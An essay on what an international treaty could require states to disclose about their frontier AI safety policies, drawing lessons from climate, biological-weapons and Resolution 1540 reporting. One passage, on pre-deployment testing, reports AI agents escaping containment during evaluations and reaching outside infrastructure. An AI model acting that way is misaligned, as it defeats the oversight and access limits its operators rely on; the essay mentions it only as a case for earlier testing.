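# What a Treaty Could Require States to Disclose About Their Frontier AI Safety Policies

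## What a treaty could ask states to declare

A frontier AI safety policy is the set of binding or voluntary rules a state uses to try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Several governments have one. In a November 2026 paper, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University compared the United States, the European Union and Saudi Arabia. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, he found that preventive rules are forming in all three but differ in scope, legal force and enforcement. The US federal process is voluntary, for instance, while California and the EU impose binding duties.

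No treaty requires states to align their frontier AI safety policies, or even to describe them in a common form. Requiring a common description is a much more modest goal than requiring alignment. A treaty could let each state choose its own policy but require it to declare certain facts about that policy, such as which models it covers and what developers must test.

### Free policies, binding disclosure

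This idea borrows from pledge-and-review, a treaty design in which states set their own commitments, publish them in an agreed form and submit them to review. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol, held participants to collectively negotiated emissions targets. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, an essay last updated in February 2025, suggests that Kyoto's strictness probably kept out some large polluters, including the United States. The Paris Agreement let each country pick its own target and drew more than 190 parties, but its legal duties are weaker. Each party must submit a target, and a stronger one each time, but is not legally bound to reach it. Political pressure is supposed to make parties meet their targets.

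It often doesn't, and the same essay lists the familiar complaints: some states announce goals they cannot meet, others aim low because they expect no consequences, and governments hesitate to criticise each other for fear of exposing their own shortfalls. A disclosure treaty for AI would have the same problems. At best it would expose weak policies without strengthening them, and only if states gave their answers in a form that readers could compare.

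Applied to AI, the procedure might let each state adopt whatever policy it likes, including none, but require it to file a national statement that answers a fixed list of items. A secretariat would publish the statements together, other governments would ask questions about them, and each state would file again after a set interval or a specified event. A state would break the treaty by failing to file, leaving an item blank or answering falsely, but not by having a lax policy.

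Each item on the list is an information element, something that every state must disclose about its policy without being told what the policy must be. "State your compute threshold, if any" is an information element, but "Adopt a threshold of 10^25 FLOP" is not, because it prescribes the policy. A state with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a state with one ten times higher and a state with none could all comply with the first instruction. The second would require two of them to change their rules.

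The words "if any" make "none" a complete answer, which reporting systems call a nil return. Without them, the question implies that every state has a compute threshold, and a state that regulates by company revenue would have to invent a number or leave a gap. Careless drafting can thus imply that states should have a particular policy. "Name your independent testing body" has the same defect, because it implies that such a body exists.

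### Frontier models, training compute and testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, and laws differ on which models qualify.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of adjustable parameters in the model and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under 10^25. Compute appeals to legislators because a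 developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is.

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model before a specified event. Testers might check whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it slips out of its operator's control. The event must be specified because "deployment" can mean public release or first use inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This incident and similar ones at Anthropic happened before the systems reached customers, according to Biometric Update. A test due only at public release can come too late for such an accident.

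### Six candidate elements

Six items seem plausible for the list. The table gives example wording for each, next to an instruction on the same subject that would dictate what states do rather than ask them to declare it.

| Candidate element | Wording that asks for disclosure | Wording that prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage thresholds | State the line above which your rules apply to a model or developer, if any | Adopt a threshold of 10^25 FLOP |
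| Responsible agencies | Name the body that receives developers' safety reports, if any | Set up a national AI safety institute |
| Risk assessment methods | Name the method or standard that developers must follow, if any | Make developers follow a particular international standard |
| Timelines | Give the date on which each duty begins to apply | Bring all duties into force by a given date |
| Pre-deployment testing arrangements | State who tests, and before which event, if your policy provides for tests | Require an outside test before every public release |
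| Update cadence | Give the date or event that will prompt your next statement | Renew the statement every two years |

Timelines and update cadence are easy to confuse. A timeline is the part of a policy that sets when a developer's duty starts, while update cadence is how often a state updates its national statement, and so how soon the information may be out of date. Negotiators could prescribe the same cadence for every state, such as every two years, without restricting any state's choice of policy, which is not true of the other items.

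The candidates also differ in how easily a government could evade them. A government would have little room to be vague about the name of an agency or the date a duty takes effect. A risk assessment method is a whole procedure, though, and a government could write ten pages about it while telling other governments very little.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments moved quickly on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, mostly through declarations. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission signed it. They asked companies for transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts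 with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that it does not specify the technical thresholds or create a global testing regime, and that governments would have to negotiate both. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the text on 22 September.

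Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of 9 November, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It comes closer to a disclosure duty than anything else in recent diplomacy. According to the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories agree to publish the findings of "our evaluations", apart from sensitive results, in a standardised format meant to make them comparable. They also agree to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. Developers separately commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.

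These publication commitments concern models and do not oblige a government to describe its own policy, so a reader of the future repository might learn how a model performed in a test without learning whether the state had required the test. The text also leaves the standardised format for later, and the word "our" does not make clear whether ministries, public institutes or companies will publish. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

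Published versions of the declaration differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's page, published a day later, lists nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new endorsements, which explains the extra states but not the missing company. The French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent priorities on which the participants agreed, but the Canadian version omits it, perhaps because Canada posted an earlier draft.

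The more serious gap is that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by 10 November, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, as Stanciuc noted. A disclosure treaty without the United States and China would allow comparison only of the policies of states that host few of the leading developers.

The United States has stated its opposition explicitly. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

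A disclosure treaty might avoid this objection because it prescribes no policy. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a compatible position after the Paris meeting, stressing that states could pursue different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The United States seems less likely to accept such a treaty. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, a forum for policy discussion, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Neither can impose a duty on anyone, yet at the Assembly's next session the US representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations summary of the debate. A government that objects to a panel and a forum will probably object to a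 binding questionnaire, at least under UN auspices. It may be more open to narrow bargains, such as the limited US–China deal on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation also describes.

The UN membership divided further in November, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Reports disagree on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release of 25 November. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* gives 42, as does 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relies on the Russian agency TASS. The press release would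 ordinarily be the better authority, but EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade text at the same meeting, so its figure may be a copying error.

The 57 votes against are a poor measure of states' willingness to disclose. Norway, whose prime minister had launched the Call for Control two months earlier, voted no, and so did Japan, which had just signed the Paris Declaration. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained because developing countries lacked secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue. That complaint is relevant to a reporting treaty because most UN members host no frontier developer, so a long list of items to declare would create work for their ministries and yield mainly nil returns.

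No treaty negotiations have taken place in December. The General Assembly's plenary is due to take up the Russian draft this month, and an informal plenary on responsible AI follows on 15 December, ahead of the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The United States is meanwhile acting through an accord with companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The United States could include these commitments and their dates in a national statement on its approach without changing anything it does. Britain intends to put AI at the forefront of its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a more promising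 venue than a declaration that neither has signed.

### Proposals for an "AI Paris Agreement"

Several writers have proposed modelling an AI treaty on climate agreements. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes combining the flexibility of climate diplomacy with the discipline of nuclear control by pairing regular updates and mutual pressure with testing, limits and verification. Her agreement would set a common definition of frontier models, establish "thresholds for enhanced scrutiny" and require incident reports. It would also cover shared evaluation standards, the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the use of AI in sensitive sectors and independent tests of dangerous systems. Technical and political bodies would review each part and strengthen it over time.

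That is more prescriptive than pledge-and-review, because states would have to adopt common definitions and shared standards, but it is still only a list of topics. Other proposals are equally general or more so. The abstract of *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* proposes voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, with phased implementation and technical help for developing countries, but names no information that a state would have to supply. The essay in Harvard International Review explains the duty to submit a pledge but not what an AI pledge should contain. It also observes that most experts who compare AI with climate would rather copy the climate panel, which assesses the science, than the climate treaties.

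A proposal can reasonably start with topics and leave the details for later, as climate negotiators did when they settled the list of information that accompanies each pledge only after the Paris Agreement. But a topic alone doesn't tell states what to report. For example, an official filling in Palacio's "thresholds for enhanced scrutiny" would need to know whether to give the state's own threshold or confirm a shared one, whether to measure it in FLOP, revenue or model capabilities, whether further training after release adds to the total, and what to write if the state has no threshold. Without these instructions, two states could both write "yes" despite having quite different laws, or answer differently despite having identical ones.

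## When a required item of information helps comparison

Governments often require disclosure where direct regulation is impractical. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010, for instance, requires calorie counts on menus but does not restrict what restaurants serve. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung call such rules, which compel disclosure to achieve a specific objective, "targeted transparency". A treaty on frontier AI policies would apply this method to states, which show little sign of accepting common rules.

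Required disclosure sometimes works very well. In 1997 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

Disclosure of medical errors worked much less well. The US Institute of Medicine reported in 1999 that errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. Some hospitals were ten times safer than others. But it often took an expert investigation to tell an error from other kinds of harm, some disciplinary records were scattered among county courthouses, and most patients ignored the hospital report cards and followed their doctor's advice.

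Fung and colleagues explain such differences with what they call the action cycle. An organisation publishes a fact, users notice it and act on it, and the organisation notices their reaction and changes what it does. A diner sees the letter grade when choosing where to eat, and the owner soon sees the effect on sales. Hospital patients rarely act on published information, because they seldom choose a hospital freely or plan their stay.

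States have no customers to respond to what they disclose, so someone else has to. *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact* (Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts, 2019) describes six routes by which reporting could lead states to promise more in climate policy. Most of them work through pressure, learning or reassurance.

### Pressure, learning and reassurance

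Pressure on a state can come from other governments, foreign campaigners or the government's opponents at home. States care about these critics' judgments partly because they want others to cooperate with them later. To apply pressure, a critic must be able to show that one state does less than another. The critic therefore needs answers from nearly every state, in the same units and for the same date, and some view of how much is enough. The Paris Agreement's rules forbid its expert reviewers to offer such a view, so a state can file a complete report on time while doing almost nothing about emissions, as Weikmans and colleagues point out. Comparison could also weaken the pressure, because a government with no AI policy might feel relieved to find that a hundred others had written "none".

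States need a different kind of information to learn from disclosure. Officials who compile a national statement may discover gaps in their own policy, and officials elsewhere may find something worth copying. They will want to know why a threshold was set where it is and what it costs to enforce. Prose can explain this and a column of numbers can't, even if no two states write it in the same way. According to Weikmans and colleagues, the evidence that governments learn from one another's climate reviews is mostly anecdotal.

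Reassurance matters when a government would accept strict rules for its own developers but fears that its rivals won't. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work on treaties includes *Transparency, Norms, and Strategic Interaction* (1998), are the best-known proponents of the "managerial" view of compliance. On this view, states usually intend to keep their treaties, and most breaches come from ambiguous wording, weak administration or slow change rather than calculated cheating. If so, openness can reduce the need for enforcement, because states that are willing to comply can see that others are complying too. Critics reply that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little that states wouldn't have done anyway. A disclosure treaty seems open to this criticism. States might well file their statements, because filing doesn't require them to change their policies,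 but still learn little about what their rivals' developers do.

Arms control sets a harder standard. Antonia Handler Chayes writes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that potential violators need to be deterred and compliers reassured, and that even during the Cold War verification did both only on a very limited basis. Reassurance therefore depends on answers that a suspicious reader can check. The means of checking are still immature in AI, so a state can prove that it has a law much more easily than it can prove that its developers obey it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of dialogues among AI scientists, urges states to make their safety frameworks measurable on a common scale. It also calls for research into methods that may one day let states verify one another's safety claims.

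### Six tests

Pressure, learning and reassurance make different demands, but between them they suggest six tests for a candidate item:

1. The answer varies between states.
2. Two readers would record the same answer.
3. Someone would decide differently because of it.
4. Someone can check it.
5. It is not already available in comparable form.
6. Its cost is proportionate.

If a treaty required governments to say whether they take AI safety seriously, they would all say yes, so the question would be useless for comparison. But states sometimes hope for identical answers because they are reassuring, for example when every party confirms that its rules cover state-owned developers. An item should therefore count as helping comparison if states could realistically give different answers, even if they all agree this year.

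Requiring that two readers record the same answer rules out most vague prose, but readers can still agree on a misleading figure. Under the Paris Agreement, as Weikmans and colleagues explain, a donor may report a loan at face value, so a $50 million loan can look equal to a $50 million grant. Both figures are accurate, and any two readers would record them the same way. The question therefore has to specify the unit and what to include in the count before anyone answers.

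The test of whether an item would inform a decision comes from the action cycle. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) analysed eighteen US and international disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Negotiators should be able to name a user and a decision for each item, since general interest in the subject isn't enough to justify requiring it. For example, a ministry might use an answer to decide whether to accept another state's safety tests in place of its own, or a developer might use it to decide where to launch a model.

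A citation to the legal text makes it easy to check whether a national statement describes the policy correctly. Checking whether developers follow the policy takes inspectors, so a national statement can't realistically offer that. Even a correct statement may mislead if a state exploits the definitions. Fung and colleagues report that after the United States began to require factories to disclose toxic releases, manufacturers cut their overall releases, but some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, and others changed only their estimating methods.

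Most AI laws are public, but a treaty can still help by asking states about them, because public documents can be hard to use. A reader in Nairobi who wants to know South Korea's threshold has to find the statute, get a translation and check for amendments. If a reliable tracker has already done this for every state, the treaty adds only official confirmation. That still has some value, because a government can disown a researcher's reading of its law more easily than its own.

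The statements create work for the states that write them and for whoever reviews them. Carnegie Endowment (1998) described officials struggling to keep up with the "endless reporting requirements" of international institutions. Weikmans and colleagues cite an estimate that one country's climate review takes 153 working days if the reviewers visit and 83 if they don't. At the lower rate, one round for 50 states would take 4,150 working days. Reviewing a few answers about AI law should take far less time than reviewing an emissions inventory, but every question that needs a page of prose adds to the work. A state that hosts no frontier developer should be able to finish its statement in an afternoon.

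An item that fails the test of variation or of consistent reading is useless for comparison, even if it costs little. But cost and availability are matters of degree. All six tests rest on analogy, since the evidence comes from restaurants, hospitals, factories and climate reports. In 2004, Fung and colleagues expressly left open whether their framework would fit international disclosure.

### One element in two wordings

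Three imaginary states could define their coverage thresholds as follows. State A regulates models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and counts any further training after release toward that total. State B uses the same threshold but counts only the original training. State C regulates developers above a certain revenue, regardless of compute.

Suppose states had to answer an open question such as "How does your policy determine which AI models it covers?" State A could reply that its law takes a risk-based approach to the most capable general-purpose models, State B that its rules apply to advanced systems in proportion to their risks, and State C that it concentrates on large developers to avoid burdening small firms. All three replies would be true, but a developer could not tell from any of them whether its next model was covered.

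A fixed-form question is answered with a number, date, name or choice from a list. For example, a treaty could include this question: "Give the training compute, in FLOP, at or above which a model falls under your rules, or write 'none'. Does training after release count towards the total? Cite the provision." State A would answer "10^25" and "yes", State B "10^25" and "no", and State C "none".

Without the second part of that question, which covers later training, both states would write 10^25 and their policies would look identical. Yet if a model takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and its developer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP after release, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25, and the model falls under State A's rules, which count later training, but not State B's. A badly designed fixed-form question can hide a difference more convincingly than vague prose, because a number looks precise.

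| Test | Open question | Fixed-form question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer varies between states | Partly: the prose varies, but not in step with the policies | Yes: the three states give three different answers |
| Two readers record the same answer | No: readers must interpret "advanced" and "risk-based" | Yes, once the question fixes the unit and the counting rule |
| Someone decides differently | Hardly: a developer can't tell whether the rules apply | Yes: the developer learns that it must comply in A but not in B |
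| Someone can check it | No: "risk-based" fits almost any law | Yes, against the cited provision |
| Not already available in comparable form | No: the answer repeats public law in looser words | Partly: the law is public, but readers must find and translate it |
| Cost is proportionate | Doubtful: someone must draft, translate and interpret the text | Yes: an official who knows the law can answer quickly |

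A fixed-form question is clearly better for comparing compute thresholds, partly because a threshold is already a number. A risk assessment method would be much harder to report in a fixed form.

### A published rubric as a check

No state has filed a statement of this kind, so the tests have not been tried directly. The closest parallel is the rubric in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) for comparing the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. It has 25 criteria, divided into sub-criteria that evaluators score from 1 to 5. The evaluators are outsiders reading official documents, whereas under a treaty each state would report on its own policies. But the rubric and the treaty both need items that different people will interpret in the same way.

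Several of the rubric's rules closely match the tests. Prabhakar and colleagues kept a sub-criterion only if it named a distinct feature that an evaluator could identify and justify from the sources. They also split items that combined features which can differ in practice. For the same reason, a compute threshold is a separate item from the rule on later training. Every score must cite a provision, and evaluators must score independently and measure their agreement before discussing differences.

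Their selection rules include nothing like the test of decisions or the test of availability, which may help explain the rubric's length. They acknowledge that applying the rubric in detail will take time. A research team can spend that time on eight jurisdictions more easily than a treaty can require a hundred ministries to spend it.

The rubric from Prabhakar and colleagues challenges the fixed-form approach on one point. They argue that evaluators should judge all of a state's official instruments as of a stated date, rather than its best-known law. Britain, for example, has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators, so it could truthfully answer "none" when asked for its AI law and give the wrong impression. In the United States, federal policy is spread across executive orders and agency powers, while individual states supply many of the binding rules, so two readers could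 record different answers depending on whether they counted California's laws. Each treaty question should therefore cover every official instrument in force on a given date and specify whether state or provincial law counts.

The portfolio argument also shows a weakness in testing items one at a time. An agency's name might look trivial on its own and fail the test of decisions, but a threshold means little if no agency has the power to enforce it. Before dropping an item, negotiators should check whether readers need it to interpret another.

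Both the agreement and the disagreement are between two sets of arguments. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet applied the rubric to complete portfolios or measured how often evaluators agree, so they provide no data on whether such tests work.

### Do the questions dictate the policy?

"None" counts as a full answer in the box for a compute threshold, so the secretariat should not send a reminder to a state that writes it. This answers the possible objection, from a government that dislikes compute thresholds, that the box amounts to an instruction to adopt one. The form should also have room for other kinds of threshold, such as revenue or model capability. Otherwise State C, which regulates its developers, would appear to have no rules.

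The secretariat should also refrain from grading. In the rubric, a portfolio with no provision on a point scores 1, the lowest mark, which is reasonable for researchers who think the provision ought to exist. The secretariat could not do the same under a treaty that promised to leave policy to states. The treaty could, however, borrow the rubric's rule that evaluators record an absent provision separately from one that is "not scorable", meaning that the evidence doesn't settle whether it exists. States should likewise write "none" in their national statements when they have no provision, rather than leave the item blank.

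These safeguards answer only part of the objection. Newspapers and campaigners would still rank states by their answers, and a state that answered "none" would look bad beside one that answered 10^25. As Fung and colleagues stress, disclosure systems always have a regulatory purpose, even though they let disclosers decide how to respond. If negotiators rely on pressure to improve weak policies, they can't also promise that the questions will exert no pressure.

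### Box-ticking and missing context

Fixed-form questions may also reward governments for having the right documents. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it creates no fines or criminal penalties for companies. A yes-or-no question about whether a state has an AI law would get the same answer for Japan as for the EU. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can underrate informal guidance that companies follow and overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces. A government could even pass a law with no real effect just so it could answer yes.

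An optional note of perhaps 100 words beside each answer would restore some of the context. Singapore could use one to explain how firms apply its voluntary guidance, and officials elsewhere could learn from it. The note would not help with empty laws. For those, it would be better for the treaty to ask for a number, date or named penalty instead of a yes or no where possible, since a state without a real rule would find these details harder to supply.

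Notes need limits too, or states will put their real answers there and turn the form back into an essay. A note should not be able to change the answer beside it. If many states add the same qualification, the parties should make it a separate question when they next revise the form.

A treaty should let states leave out the note but no other part of a required item. Under the Paris Agreement, each developing country decides for itself whether it needs the lighter reporting rules, and reviewers may not question its decision. Weikmans and colleagues warn that some states could choose the easiest requirements, which would leave readers unable to compare the data.

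## What required lists of information have produced in other treaties

The Paris Agreement has the closest existing counterpart to a list of information elements. Parties choose their own climate pledges, but in December 2018 they agreed on what information must accompany them. Annex I to the UN climate convention's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (UNFCCC, 2018), also known as Decision 4/CMA.1, sets out this information in 30 lettered items under seven headings.

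### Seven headings for a climate pledge

The first heading covers the reference point, which a reader needs to interpret any percentage. Suppose a country emitted 500 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2005 and 400 million in 2020. A pledge to cut emissions 40% below the 2005 level sounds much tougher than a pledge to cut them 25% below the 2020 level, but both leave 300 million tonnes. Annex I therefore has parties give the reference year, the value in that year and the target as a number. The next two headings cover the pledge's start and end dates and the sectors and gases it includes.

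Most of the annex is less exact. Fewer than a third of the 30 items could be answered with a number, a date, a name or a choice from a list. Under the heading on planning, for example, parties are asked to describe their national circumstances, public participation and best practices. Under another, they explain why they consider their own pledge fair and ambitious, and no government is likely to say that its pledge is unfair or unambitious.

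The wording of the duty became stricter over time. In 2015 the parties agreed only that the information "may include, as appropriate" a number of topics. By 2018 the wording was "shall provide", qualified by "as applicable". A party must now use the list, but it can leave out items that don't fit its kind of pledge. This helps poor countries that pledge projects rather than a number of tonnes of emissions, and the annex lets them supply "other relevant information" instead of a numerical baseline. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether a missing item didn't apply or the government preferred not to answer. A written "not applicable" would remove that doubt.

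Readers can compare some of the answers. C2ES's *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions*, a June 2024 paper from a climate policy institute, reports that 66% of current pledges covered all sectors and 44% covered all greenhouse gases. Counts like these are possible because sectors and gases come from standard lists. But C2ES suggests that parties should agree on common metrics, because they apply the climate panel's metrics inconsistently.

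The same paper reports that, alongside the information list, negotiators were supposed to write guidance on the "features" of pledges, meaning roughly what a pledge should look like. After several rounds of talks they had not agreed on any. That the parties could still accept a duty to explain their pledges is encouraging for a disclosure treaty, since they could not agree on what the pledges should contain.

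The headings have the following rough counterparts in frontier AI policy.

| Climate heading | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Coverage threshold, and the rules in force on a stated date | An AI policy has no baseline quantity that it promises to cut |
| Time frames | Dates on which duties begin | Little: an AI law may simply have several dates |
| Scope and coverage | Models, developers and dangers covered | Gases and sectors have standard lists, but AI dangers have no internationally agreed one |
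| Planning processes | Responsible agencies and public consultation | An agency has a name, but the rest needs an essay |
| Assumptions and methods | Counting rules and risk assessment methods | AI has no common methods like those of the climate panel |
| Fairness and ambition | Why the state considers its policy adequate | Every state will defend its own policy |
| Contribution to the treaty's objective | How the policy serves the treaty's aim | Paris has a temperature goal, while a treaty that leaves policy to states may have no measurable aim |

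Pre-deployment testing has no counterpart in the annex. Update cadence appears elsewhere in the agreement, which requires a new pledge every five years.

The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have a similar warming effect, so readers can compare emissions from one country's cattle with those from another's power stations. Nobody can convert a revenue threshold into a compute threshold, or say how many in-house tests equal one test by outsiders. Compute can be measured in FLOP, but that is only a proxy for danger. An AI treaty could therefore let readers compare states' rules, but not how much safety those rules deliver.

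The review schedule would not suit an AI treaty well either. The parties will begin to review the information list in 2027 and aim to decide on changes in 2028, ten years after adopting it. Ten years ago, no one had trained a model at 10^25 FLOP, so a list of AI questions written then would probably not have mentioned that threshold.

### The biological weapons forms

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any system of verification. To make up for this, its parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their biological activities every year. They later expanded this exchange, which continues today, into a set of forms called confidence-building measures. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) describes the forms and reports interviews with 53 experts, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations.

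The current forms cover research laboratories and biodefence programmes (Form A), abnormal disease outbreaks (B), scientific publications (C), legislation (E), past offensive programmes (F) and vaccine factories (G). The parties abolished Form D, on scientific contacts. On the cover page, a state can mark each form "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare". The first, a nil return, lets a state with no vaccine factory complete Form G in seconds. The second also saves work, but readers have to find the state's last full answer, and any mistake in it stays in place.

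The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses nil declarations. The OPCW (2026), which implements the convention, lists 66 states that declared relevant activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and six more that filed nil declarations. Listing those six separately distinguishes them from states that sent nothing.

Participation in the biological weapons exchange was poor for decades, with fewer than half of the parties filing returns in any year before 2021. In 2023 the number of returns passed 100 for the first time, reaching 104, a little over half of the membership. The parties can read every return, but only 31 were open to the public, because each state decides whether to publish its own. A researcher outside government could therefore compare only about a sixth of the parties.

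One cause is that nobody has settled whether states must file. The parties called the measures "politically binding" in 1986, and Shearer and colleagues found that delegations still disagree about whether this makes filing mandatory or voluntary. A treaty on AI policy could avoid the dispute by stating in its text that states must file.

The returns that do arrive vary in quality. Interviewees worried about deliberate omissions but also described innocent errors. States differ over what counts as "biodefence", and key terms change meaning in translation. No one is responsible for checking returns and asking states about gaps. An AI questionnaire that asked about "frontier models" without defining them would have the same faults. Interviewees also thought that states rarely share anything that is incriminating or not already available elsewhere, which limits how much a declaration can reassure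 a suspicious rival.

Form E is the most relevant to AI because it concerns national law. According to the interviewees, a description of how a state implements its laws would build more confidence than the current lists of laws and regulations. Implementation is hard to describe without prose, so fixed-form questions could cover only part of it, such as the name of the enforcing agency or the number of inspections last year.

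Several interviewees considered other parts of the forms redundant. When the exchange began, a list of a country's scientific papers was hard to obtain. Now anyone can search PubMed, a public database of medical research, and outbreak reports appear online long before states file their yearly forms. The forms have barely changed since the exchange began. Laboratory space, for instance, has become a weaker guide to danger because researchers can now do on a small scale what once took a large facility. Requirements about training compute could become outdated in the same way if developers found methods that needed much less of it.

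Few people seem to use the returns. The convention's small support unit reports how many states file but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse what they write. That leaves the analysis to each government, and most have other priorities. Shearer and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which states see little value in the exchange, so they don't file, which reduces its value further. The same could happen under an AI treaty if its secretariat only posted states' statements on a website.

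Many delegations said that collecting information for the exchange helped them understand their own laboratories and laws and find gaps, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone reading the submissions. CBW Events, which reports on biological weapons meetings, makes a similar point about the 2025 session. Weikmans and colleagues hoped climate reporting would produce this kind of learning, which requires a government to do the work itself.

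### Tables that experts fill in

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, through measures such as criminal laws, physical security and export controls. States describe these measures in national reports. A Group of Experts serving the Council's 1540 Committee, rather than the states themselves, then sorts the information into a standard table, or matrix, for each state. The committee publishes the blank form, titled *Current Matrix Template*, alongside the completed matrices.

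A reader can look up the same row for two countries without reading two reports in different styles. The answers should also be more consistent than those in the biological weapons forms, because one group of experts applies the same definitions to every state. The ministry has less to do, because it can describe its laws in its own way and leave the classification and much of the updating to the experts. The 1540 Committee (2025) said that it and the experts would start to update each state's information in 2026, ahead of a review due before December 2027, and encouraged states to send anything new.

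Having experts fill in the forms shifts the work to a small panel, which must keep track of the laws of 193 states and depends on the Council for its staff. According to UNODA's *1540er* (2026), the June newsletter of the UN disarmament office, many Council members stressed the need to fill vacancies in the Group of Experts before the 2027 review. A shortage of UN staff leaves the forms themselves out of date, whereas it would delay only the analysis if governments filled in their own forms.

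Experts can also misread a law, and an empty cell may mean that the state has no measure or that the experts did not find one. The separate label Prabhakar and colleagues use for points the evidence doesn't settle would help here. A government as wary of UN oversight as the United States might still object to the whole exercise.

An AI treaty could combine the two methods. The secretariat would draft answers from published law and send them to the government to confirm or correct, and the statement would become official only when the government signed it. A small state with no frontier developer might then only have to check a page of answers that all read "none". Delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention already do something similar when they start from last year's return instead of a blank form. But a busy official might approve the draft without reading it, and the government would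 then lose the chance to discover gaps in its own policy.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, already contains a reporting duty. The Council is a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than frontier safety, but its general duties on risk management could apply to frontier models.

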